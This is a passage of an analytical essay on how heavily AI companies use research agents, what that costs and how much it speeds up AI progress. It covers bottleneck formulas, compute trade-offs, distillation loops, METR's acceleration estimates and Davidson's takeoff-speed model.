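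Heavy use inside AI companies has three other possible explanations, each with some support. The first is that current models are especially good at coding, and AI research involves a lot of it. OpenAI's agents did mostly coding in January, when the median researcher was still spending very little. This would explain why AI researchers use agents more than lawyers do, but software firms should then use them just as much.

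Early access to new models, which doesn't depend on willingness to pay, is probably more important. It could explain why OpenAI's spending jumped in late July and why the gains that Anthropic's staff reported doubled when they moved to a newer model.

Finally, the difference may be smaller than it looks. Outside programmers are adopting the same tools, and some may use agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher. Many software firms could justify spending $600, which is the price of five hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. Probably few would spend $7,000 a day on each of their heaviest users. If the price premium matters in these figures, it is among the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers.

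The figures published so far show that AI companies are quickly handing research over to agents. They don't show that this is happening because the companies are willing to pay more, and early access to models explains the timing at least as well.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is the cost per completed task. OpenAI already estimates how long a task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and it knows how many tokens the agent used. It could publish the cost per success for tasks of each length. An outside software firm could calculate the same figure from its bills.

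Suppose the two firms use the same model at the same time, and researchers match their tasks by difficulty and by how easy the results are to check. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern for eight-hour tasks, where the limits in the earlier example were $400 for a typical employer and $4,000 for an AI company.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| AI companies pay more per task | Similar use on tasks under $400, much more use by the AI company between $400 and $4,000 |
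| Models are best at code | Similar use on coding tasks at every price, less use by both firms on other tasks |
| Staff get new models first | A large difference before a model's release, which shrinks soon afterwards at the same price |
| Other employers adapt slowly | More use by the AI company even on tasks under $400 |

Price cuts offer another way to test whether cost limits outside use. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. An employer willing to pay up to $400 per task could then afford tasks that used to cost up to about $667. If price had been the obstacle, outside use should have risen most for tasks that used to cost between $400 and $667, while internal use of agents for the same tasks should have barely changed. But customers might also have used Opus 5.5 more because it was a better model.

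Price cuts on existing models would avoid that problem, but Zhu found that companies rarely make them. An AI company could run the test itself by offering randomly selected business customers a discount on a model they already use, and recording whether they start giving it harder tasks or just more of the same ones.

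## Whether the added labour speeds up AI progress

Agents could take over most of a company's research work without its next model arriving much sooner, because the work left to people and the supply of chips both limit the pace of progress.

### The work that agents don't do

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent writing code. If agents write the code ten times as fast, that part takes half a week. The other work still takes five weeks, so the project takes five and a half weeks and goes 1.8 times as fast.

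In general, if agents take over a share *f* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share handed to agents | Agents 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

If agents do half of the work, they can at most double the pace of research, even if they finish their half instantly. If they do 80% of the work at ten times human speed, the 20% left to people takes up 71% of the total time. OpenAI expects that in its own research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

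The share in the formula is a share of time, so the amount of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to produce a model, agents that wrote all of the code instantly would make the whole process 1.7 times as fast. For a twelvefold speed-up, agents would have to take over work that accounts for at least 92% of the time.

The formula also assumes that people and agents take turns. If they can work at the same time, the project takes only as long as the slower part, and the 3.6 in the table becomes 5. Some of this overlap already happens. Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

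Failed attempts reduce the gain. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and that a person starts from scratch whenever the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, people still spend 10% + 54% = 64% of the original time, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast.

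The table below shows the same calculation for particular kinds of work. The success rates come from OpenAI's update and from a Russian news report on it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work | Agents succeed alone | Human time still needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 38% | 2.6 |
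| Launching training runs | 35% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% | 81% | 1.2 |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | 85% | 1.2 |

These speed-ups may be underestimates, because a researcher who steps in early can sometimes rescue a failing attempt. They may also be overestimates, because checking can take longer than a tenth of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not account for all of the improvement since March.

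Agents do worst at work on serving code and reinforcement learning environments, both of which matter a good deal to the next model. Better serving code increases the output of every chip. Environments are the sets of tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning, so a shortage of good ones limits what a model can learn.

People also still come up with most of the ideas. OpenAI asked the researchers behind two recent models where the core ideas had come from. The team responsible for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, credited people with all of its core ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, members of that team described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who handle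 later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Infobae reports that one of the people interviewed had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long.

### Four uses for the same chips

An AI company can use its chips to run agents for its staff, run experiments, train the models it will release, or serve customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, found that less than half of research computing goes into training the released models.

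Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations it took to train each released model and converted this into hours of chip time, allowing for chips never running at full speed. They priced each hour at roughly $1.50 to $3. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
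|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without them. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, which is what these figures measure, because chips sit idle more often between small runs and after failed ones.

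Within research, then, agents mainly take computing away from experiments. If agents had used a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and the final training runs had kept their share, the computing for all other research would have shrunk by 11%. The remaining experiments would have had to become about 12% more useful to make up for the loss. That seems easy to achieve with agents that catch bugs before a run starts.

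The share of computing that agents take up depends on how much computing each researcher has. If a researcher has 2,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at $2 an hour each, that computing costs $35 million a year. In August, agent use by OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher came to $1.75 million a year at API prices, or 5% of the $35 million. By October it had risen to $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year, which is 16%.

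Few companies could give every researcher 2,000 GPUs, though. Anthropic put at least $5.9 billion into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a quarter of its roughly 5,000 employees are researchers, that is about $9.4 million a year for each of them. But API prices overstate the agents' chip time. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on computing per dollar of sales, so agent use priced at $5.75 million takes about $860,000 of computing, or 9% of the $9.4 million.

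That figure is for a heavy user. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 a day in October, or about 1% of research computing per researcher. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, the average researcher used about $11,000 a day, or nearly 5%. These percentages are rough because they combine figures from two companies. OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure more than doubled between September and October. If average use doubled twice more, agents would take almost a fifth of research computing unless the company also bought more chips.

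When one use of chips stops, companies usually put them to another. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, across a group of reinforcement-learning projects, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and computing for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

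Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and ended up with about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the chips. Giving chip time to an agent therefore takes it away from another team in the company. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the substitute work was as valuable as the work it replaced.

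### Whether agents crowd out experiments

Some researchers argue that chips limit the pace of AI research far more than engineering does. If the chips are always busy, faster coding only makes the queue of experiments longer. Running more small experiments may not help much either, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and it is difficult to combine several improvements in one training run. AI companies also have plenty of money, so they could have hired more engineers if they were short of them. Agents also use chips that could have run experiments.

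The opposing view is that engineers not only run more experiments but also reduce the computing each one needs and find bugs that would otherwise waste a week of chip time. AI companies compete hard for fast, capable engineers, which would make little sense if engineering hardly affected progress. Hiring also takes months and new staff need managing, whereas a company can start and stop fifty agents within a day. Newer training methods seem to have mostly beaten older ones on small models as well as large ones, so small experiments are still informative.

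Both sides can be partly right. If researchers spend half of their time writing code and half waiting for chips, making them ten times as fast at coding makes their work overall about 1.8 times as fast, as in the first example. To gain more, they would have to reorganise the work so that they wait less, perhaps by planning the next experiment while the current one runs, or by giving more of the chips to the people who use them best.

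A survey at OpenAI gives a rough idea of what agents are worth compared with chips. The company asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

If a team's output were proportional to its computing, someone willing to give up 30% of that computing for agents would be implying that agents raise output 1.4-fold, since 1/0.7 = 1.43. The answer about staff would imply a 1.7-fold gain. But losing 30% of its computing probably reduces a team's output by less than 30%, because the team can drop its least useful experiments first. If output grew with the square root of computing or staff, the implied gains would be only 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold.

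These gains are far below the twelvefold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported for their best model. The OpenAI question was hypothetical, and a team could get through three months with fewer chips by postponing its largest runs, which would make people more willing to give up chips. Still, people had to compare agents with something else they need, which probably produces more careful answers than asking how much faster they feel.

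Agents are worth far more to these researchers than they cost. If a researcher's computing costs an estimated $9.4 million a year, 30% of it costs $2.8 million. The median researcher's agent usage, at October's rate, would cost $600,000 a year even at API prices.

Agents can also free up computing power by making code more efficient. If agents use 5% of the research chips, they offset that use if they make everything else run just over 5% faster. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents were cheaper than people for only about the first 1% of extra speed, but many people had already optimised that code. A company's own experimental code probably has more waste in it, since it may be only a week old.

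### Whether labour can replace computing

In economists' terms, this disagreement is about the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing, which measures how much a company changes its mix of the two when their relative price changes. If engineers become 1% more expensive compared with chips and the company responds by using 2% more computing per engineer, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company with plenty of labour can manage with less computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one increasingly limits how much the other can add.

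A standard formula shows why this matters. Let *C* be computing and *L* be labour, each measured relative to today's level, and let σ be the elasticity. If the two count equally at the start, research effort is

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows how research effort changes when AI multiplies labour but computing stays the same.

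| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 35 |

A tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by between 1 and 5, depending on the elasticity. The elasticity matters much more with a hundredfold increase. At 0.5, almost all of the extra labour is wasted, while at 2.6, research effort rises 35-fold.

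In principle, the elasticity can be estimated from what companies have bought in the past. Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, covering parts of 2014 to 2024, produce two conflicting estimates. The elasticity is about 2.6 if the research input is raw computing, but about −0.1 if the input is experiments close to the size of the leading models. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the margin of error includes zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would add nothing without extra large experiments.

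The two answers differ because they use opposite price trends. Over the period, a given amount of computing became much cheaper relative to an employee's pay, and companies bought far more of it per person, as they would if computing could replace people. But the leading models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so an experiment near their size became more expensive. Companies still spent more on computing, as they would if nothing could replace large experiments.

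The second answer fits better with how AI companies test ideas, since a result from a 2014-sized model would be of little use to them now. But it relies on the doubtful assumption that every company had the same ratio of research computing to training computing in every year as OpenAI had in 2024. The calculation used this fixed ratio because nobody had research computing figures for every company and year, and it made the number of large experiments a company could run practically constant. Denain and Wu's shares of 10% to 23% suggest that the ratio varies between companies, and it may have changed over time. The staff numbers also include people in sales and operations.

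Whether the added labour speeds up progress depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a company can rely on results from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can do a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size run. Agents that helped researchers design such experiments would make computing power less of a limit, while agents that only wrote code faster would reach that limit sooner.

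### Turning expensive answers into a cheaper model

Heavy spending on inference can speed up progress in another way, by producing training data. Ord describes the process in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It goes as follows:

1. A company runs its current model at great expense on a set of tasks, with long reasoning or many attempts at each one.
2. It checks the results and keeps the good ones.
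3. It trains a new model to produce results of that quality directly, which is the step called distillation.
4. It runs the new model at great expense on harder tasks and starts again.

With a perfect automatic check, the model that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds 2% of the time produces each success for $250, so 10,000 successes cost $2.5 million. If a model trained on those successes succeeds 20% of the time, the cost of a success falls to $25, and the company earns back its $2.5 million, not counting the cost of training, after about 11,000 more successes. If the success rate on harder tasks also rises from 0.2% to 2%, the cost of a success on those tasks falls from $2,500 to $250, and the company can afford to collect them for the next round of training.

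An ordinary employer that pays $250 for a task gets only the finished task. An AI company also gets an example it can use to train a new model that does later tasks more cheaply, so it has a reason to pay more than the task itself is worth. Once the company sells that model, everyone else gets the lower price too, and the company loses its head start on those tasks.

Each round could make a large difference. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. A model using a hundred times as much inference on each answer might therefore match one with ten to a hundred times as much pre-training, on tasks where extra inference helps. Distillation then keeps some of that improvement and removes most of the running cost.

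The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017 and that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose in a given position and who would win. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move it ran the network thousands of times to search through possible replies. This search chose better moves than the network did alone, but it took much more computation.

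DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The updated network was somewhat weaker than the old network with search, but stronger than the old network alone. Adding search to the updated network produced even better games to learn from, and DeepMind repeated the cycle until the program played better than any human.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which made the check easy and exact. Programming and mathematics come close. According to Ord, there were already suggestions in early 2025 that OpenAI had trained o3 on many runs of its predecessor, o1. For other subjects, he suggests having a model write many essays, edit each several times, and keep only the most original and accurate. But a person or a model has to judge originality and accuracy, and either can make mistakes.

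Those mistakes get into the training data. In the earlier example, the check let through 5% of wrong answers, and only 29% of the answers it accepted were right. A model trained on the accepted answers would learn mostly from errors that the check can't catch. Running the loop again could make this worse, because the new model would be better at producing such errors.

The loop also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Astra never solved most of the Erdős conjectures, and a model has no correct proof to learn from when it fails. A company can train the model on easier problems first, as long as there are enough tasks of intermediate difficulty. Ord adds that many methods for using extra inference plateau, and that researchers have had to do a lot of work to get past that point.

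The loop currently seems to be slow in two places. OpenAI reports that agents succeed alone only 29% of the time at building the environments that supply the tasks and checks, so people still do much of this work. Some OpenAI researchers also complain of "AI slop", low-quality output that they have to review closely before using it at a larger scale. Both problems are worst for open-ended research, which has no clear measure of success like winning at Go.

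Competitors can benefit from the loop without paying for all of it. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A competitor that does this gets the results of expensive training and research for the price of the tokens. But copying Claude's answers doesn't by itself produce a model better than Claude, so this kind of distillation helps competitors catch up more than it speeds up the leading companies.

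### The measured pace

Researchers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial with early-2025 tools in which software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is still a reason to measure the speedup rather than rely on researchers' impressions of it.

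AI was probably speeding up AI research by early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimated that AI had made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. If engineering takes up half of a project's time, making it 1.6 times as fast makes the whole project about 1.2 times as fast.

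A gain of that size would be hard to see in benchmark scores. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that it was too early to say whether progress had sped up. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was a single model, and the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

METR's November report on Anthropic had much better evidence. METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that this wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the explanation that worried Todd.

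METR's overall estimate spans a wider range than that interval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but is very uncertain about that share. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times. The same calculation for the wider range gives 1.2 to 2.6 times.

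That is compatible with a twelvefold gain in staff productivity if the staff's work determines about 45% of the pace and chips and waiting determine the rest. But METR regards the polls behind the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The figure of 1.9 may be too high. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, and AI may have improved less on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, or its scores may understate that progress, and either would make the recent pace look faster, according to Infobae and NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly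 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

A change of method could also explain part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures. A switch to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models, fitted the data best. The first reasoning models came out during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the baseline includes some of the slower progress from before the switch. People developed the first reasoning models with little help from AI agents, so this part of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

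OpenAI reports a much smaller change. Since August 2025, its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch AI index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, and the true difference could be larger because Epoch AI's estimate also covers the recent models. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer of 2026.

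Even so, OpenAI's numbers don't clearly show a doubling, although its researchers use agents heavily and many believe agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Anthropic may have gained more from AI. It may also have started from a slower pace, in which case doubling that pace would have brought it closer to its competitors without doubling the pace of the whole field.

Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have also risen quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the estimate published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, was 1.5 times or more. The estimate published with a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR got 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

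Expensive inference may not have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly as an assistant, and much less by working entirely on its own. An assistant that explains an error message or drafts a script may cost a few dollars, which any software company would pay. Most of the measured gain could therefore come from cheap help, with the fifty-attempt searches and week-long runs adding little so far. A company could test this by capping the spending per task for a random half of its research teams for a few months and comparing how much each half improved its models.

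The gain may also affect what Anthropic has to do under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though she describes this as her own reading. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing, data or better methods would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public version.

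## Growth models and the length of takeoff

Early automation of AI research could make takeoff begin sooner or go faster. It could also make takeoff look shorter than it was, if people start counting only when AI reaches the rest of the economy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) formalizes the argument in an economic growth model, the Full Takeoff Model. The model calculates, separately for the economy and for research, how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them.

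### How tasks pass to AI

At each step, the model calculates the largest training run anyone could do, the tasks AI could therefore perform, and how much faster research and the economy would grow with AI doing those tasks. That growth allows a larger training run at the next step. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three equations, one each for goods and services, chip research and software research.

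In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once someone has done a large enough training run and there is enough inference compute to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson measures training in *effective compute*, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles.

His best guess in 2023 was that AI able to perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks would take 10^32 operations to train with 2020 algorithms. AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, would take 10^36, or 10,000 times as many. He assumes that research tasks need somewhat less training than other work, so in his model AI takes over research first, regardless of how much AI companies are willing to pay.

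Let *L* be human labour, *C* the inference compute available for research, and *f* the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. In the simplest version, the amount of software research is

L^(1−f) × C^f

When *f* is 0, only the number of researchers matters, and when *f* is 1, only the amount of computing does. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers and enough computing to do the work of a million. If AI has taken over 20% of the tasks (*f* = 0.2), together they do the work of about 4,000 researchers. At 50% they do the work of about 32,000, and at 100% they do the work of a million.

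In this formula, extra computing always helps, even if people still do half of the tasks. The full model limits how much it helps. When AI takes over a share *f* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − f). Running more AIs on the automated tasks increases that multiplier, but on Davidson's best guess it never exceeds 1/(1 − f)³.

| Share of tasks AI has taken over | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
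|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

With half of the tasks automated, 1,000 researchers could therefore do the work of at most 8,000, no matter how many chips they had. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower that limit.

Automation also affects research sooner than it affects output. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that physical equipment does half the work in producing goods and services, 30% in chip research and none in software research. AI can't replace that equipment. Davidson estimates, before allowing for the ceiling, that once AI has taken over about 25% of research tasks, it contributes more to research than growing human investment does. For spending on chips, which grows with the economy, the threshold is about 45% of economic tasks.

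### Longer thinking in place of a larger training run

In the standard version of the growth model, AI can't do a task until someone has completed a large enough training run. Davidson also tried a variant in which an AI with too little training can make up for it by thinking for longer. His evidence included an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved an AI's mathematics as much as making it 30 times larger.

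The variant matters because his assumptions imply a huge surplus of inference compute. Chips that can finish a training run of 10^36 operations in four months do about 10^29 operations a second. He assumes that one copy of AGI needs 10^16 operations a second, so the same chips could run about 10 trillion copies. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI models.

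Davidson gives an example in which the training run is 100 times too small for AGI. There might be enough computing to run 100 billion copies of AGI, but the weaker model would use it less well and produce only as much as a billion copies. The table extends his example to training runs of other sizes. It assumes that the available computing shrinks along with the training run, and that weaker training always reduces output by the same factor as the training shortfall. It compares the results with 20,000 software researchers, a number he uses elsewhere, and with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion.

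| Training run too small by | Copies of AGI the chips could run | Equivalent output | Enough for research? | Enough for the economy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 10 times | 1 trillion | 100 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 100 times | 100 billion | 1 billion | Yes | No |
| 1,000 times | 10 billion | 10 million | Yes | No |

On these numbers, AI could take over all software research even if the training run were 1,000 times too small, but it could take over the whole economy only if the run were at most about 50 times too small. Software research would be fully automated almost two years before the economy if effective compute grew fivefold a year, the low end of what Davidson expects during takeoff, and about eight months before if it grew 100-fold a year.

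Thinking for longer may also be a poorer substitute for training than this. In another of Davidson's examples, a model with a tenth of the training it needs must do 100 times as much thinking to compensate. Research's lead over the economy would then grow to about two and a half years at fivefold growth, because only a small workforce could get so much extra computing per person.

Davidson thought that longer thinking could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and possibly more. Including this effect made his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean a shorter takeoff, since longer thinking could also let AI do the first 20% of tasks sooner.

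Estimates differ on how far the substitution can go. According to a reviewer's comments on the draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Davidson's thought experiments supported a substitution of a few factors of ten, while theory seemed to allow almost any amount. The reviewer's own analysis put the limit at about 1,000-fold. The reviewer also objected that the model turned the substitution off by default even though it strongly affected the results.

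In later experiments, longer runs helped a great deal on hard mathematics, but a larger budget did little for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research. The variant therefore seems more realistic for research engineering than for choosing what to study. To automate research in Davidson's sense, a company needs agents that can tell good questions from bad ones, however many agents it can run.

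The rule also doesn't account for price. It depends only on whether there are enough chips, but Davidson allows that a task may at first be very expensive for AI. He prices a brain's worth of computing at $10 an hour, so a thousand times as much would cost $10,000 an hour, far more than the average OpenAI employee. Computing would probably be much cheaper by the time such large training runs were possible. Even so, the variant should give two dates for each task, the date when AI could do it with the available chips and the possibly later date when somebody would pay for it.

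### Two starting points

Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The table shows how many years AI took to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100%, along with his own estimates after allowing for things the model leaves out. "Research" includes chip design as well as AI software. All the figures assume full automation happens by 2100.

| Percentile | Economic tasks, model | Research tasks, model | Economic tasks, Davidson's view | Research tasks, Davidson's view |
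|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The same forecast therefore gives a longer takeoff when it is timed from the automation of AI research rather than of economic tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25% for economic tasks and 10% for AI research. For a takeoff shorter than three years, the chances are 50% and 30%, respectively.

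He attributes the difference to the order of events. AI will probably have taken over more than 20% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, and it will already be speeding up progress. Counting from the economic milestone leaves out the slower early period, when AI did little of the research.

An invented history makes this easier to see.

| Date | Research tasks AI could automate | Economic tasks AI could automate |
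|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 20% | 2% |
| January 2031 | 45% | 7% |
| January 2032 | 80% | 20% |
| July 2032 | 95% | 55% |
| January 2033 | 100% | 100% |

The same takeoff lasts three years if counted from when AI can do 20% of research tasks, but one year if counted from when it can do 20% of economic tasks. Two people who use these different starting points agree about what AI could do on every date, but the one who counts from economic tasks could easily conclude that AI had improved far more suddenly.

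The two lengths are related by a simple formula:

economic takeoff = research takeoff − research's lead at 20% + research's lead at 100%

In the invented history, research reaches 20% two years before the economy does, and both reach 100% at the same time, so the economic takeoff lasts 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 year. If research had also reached 100% two years before the economy, both takeoffs would have lasted three years, with the economic one two years later.

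This limits how much the price premium can make the two takeoffs differ in length. If AI companies pay ten times as much as other employers and prices fall tenfold a year, AI takes over each task in research a year before it does in the rest of the economy. The economic takeoff then starts a year after the research takeoff and lasts just as long. If prices instead fall tenfold a year at the start of takeoff and 50-fold a year by the end, the lead shrinks from a year to about seven months, so the economic takeoff is about five months shorter than the research takeoff. Most of the two-year difference in the invented history would need another cause, such as research being easier for AI than other work.

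### What AI adds to the pace

Davidson also ran separate scenarios with and without AI speeding up research and growth. He varied how long AGI takes to arrive and how favourable the other assumptions are to a fast takeoff. The figures are the number of years AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate 100%.

| Scenario | Economic, with AI's help | Economic, without | Research, with AI's help | Research, without |
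|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| Medium timeline, fast assumptions | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium timeline, slow assumptions | 27.0 | 46.5 | 32.3 | 49.4 |

The *Takeoff speeds report* concludes that AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. This is a real acceleration, because takeoff is measured between the same milestones with and without that help. The effect is much larger than that of changing the starting point. In the medium best-guess scenario, AI's help cuts the economic takeoff from 14 years to 5, while counting research tasks instead of economic ones adds only half a year.

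AI's help matters least in the fast scenario, where it saves about half a year. Companies can make most of the needed progress by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, so better research has little time to contribute.

Whether research keeps accelerating after AI takes it over depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Davidson measures this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done doubles. With a fixed supply of chips, better software lets the company run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

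Solving his equation for constant *r* shows that the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.1 | 5.6 months | 5.3 months | 5.0 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Davidson's first estimate came from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing needed to run a model at a given level of accuracy fell 18-fold, while the number of computer vision researchers grew about 19% a year. That implies an *r* of 2.9. He then lowered the estimate to 1.1 to account for the extra attention this test had received, savings that researchers could make only once, and software coming closer to its limits. At 1.1, a small error could change the forecast from research speeding up to research slowing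 down.

That figure counts only ways to run AI of the same ability with less computing power. Davidson thinks more capable AI would raise the chance of acceleration, but limited computing for experiments would lower it. Overall, he gives about a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself, with a median of roughly 100- to 1,000-fold improvement before it slowed. So even in a model favourable to fast takeoff, handing all research to AI doesn't guarantee runaway progress.

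### How much the 2023 numbers are worth

The figure of 10^36 operations is the most important input and one of the least certain. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which partly rely on comparisons with the human brain. The reviewer distrusted those comparisons and would not have been surprised if AI could match the brain with 1% as many connections. New methods, such as getting an AI to reason step by step, might also bring AGI much sooner than the growth model predicted.

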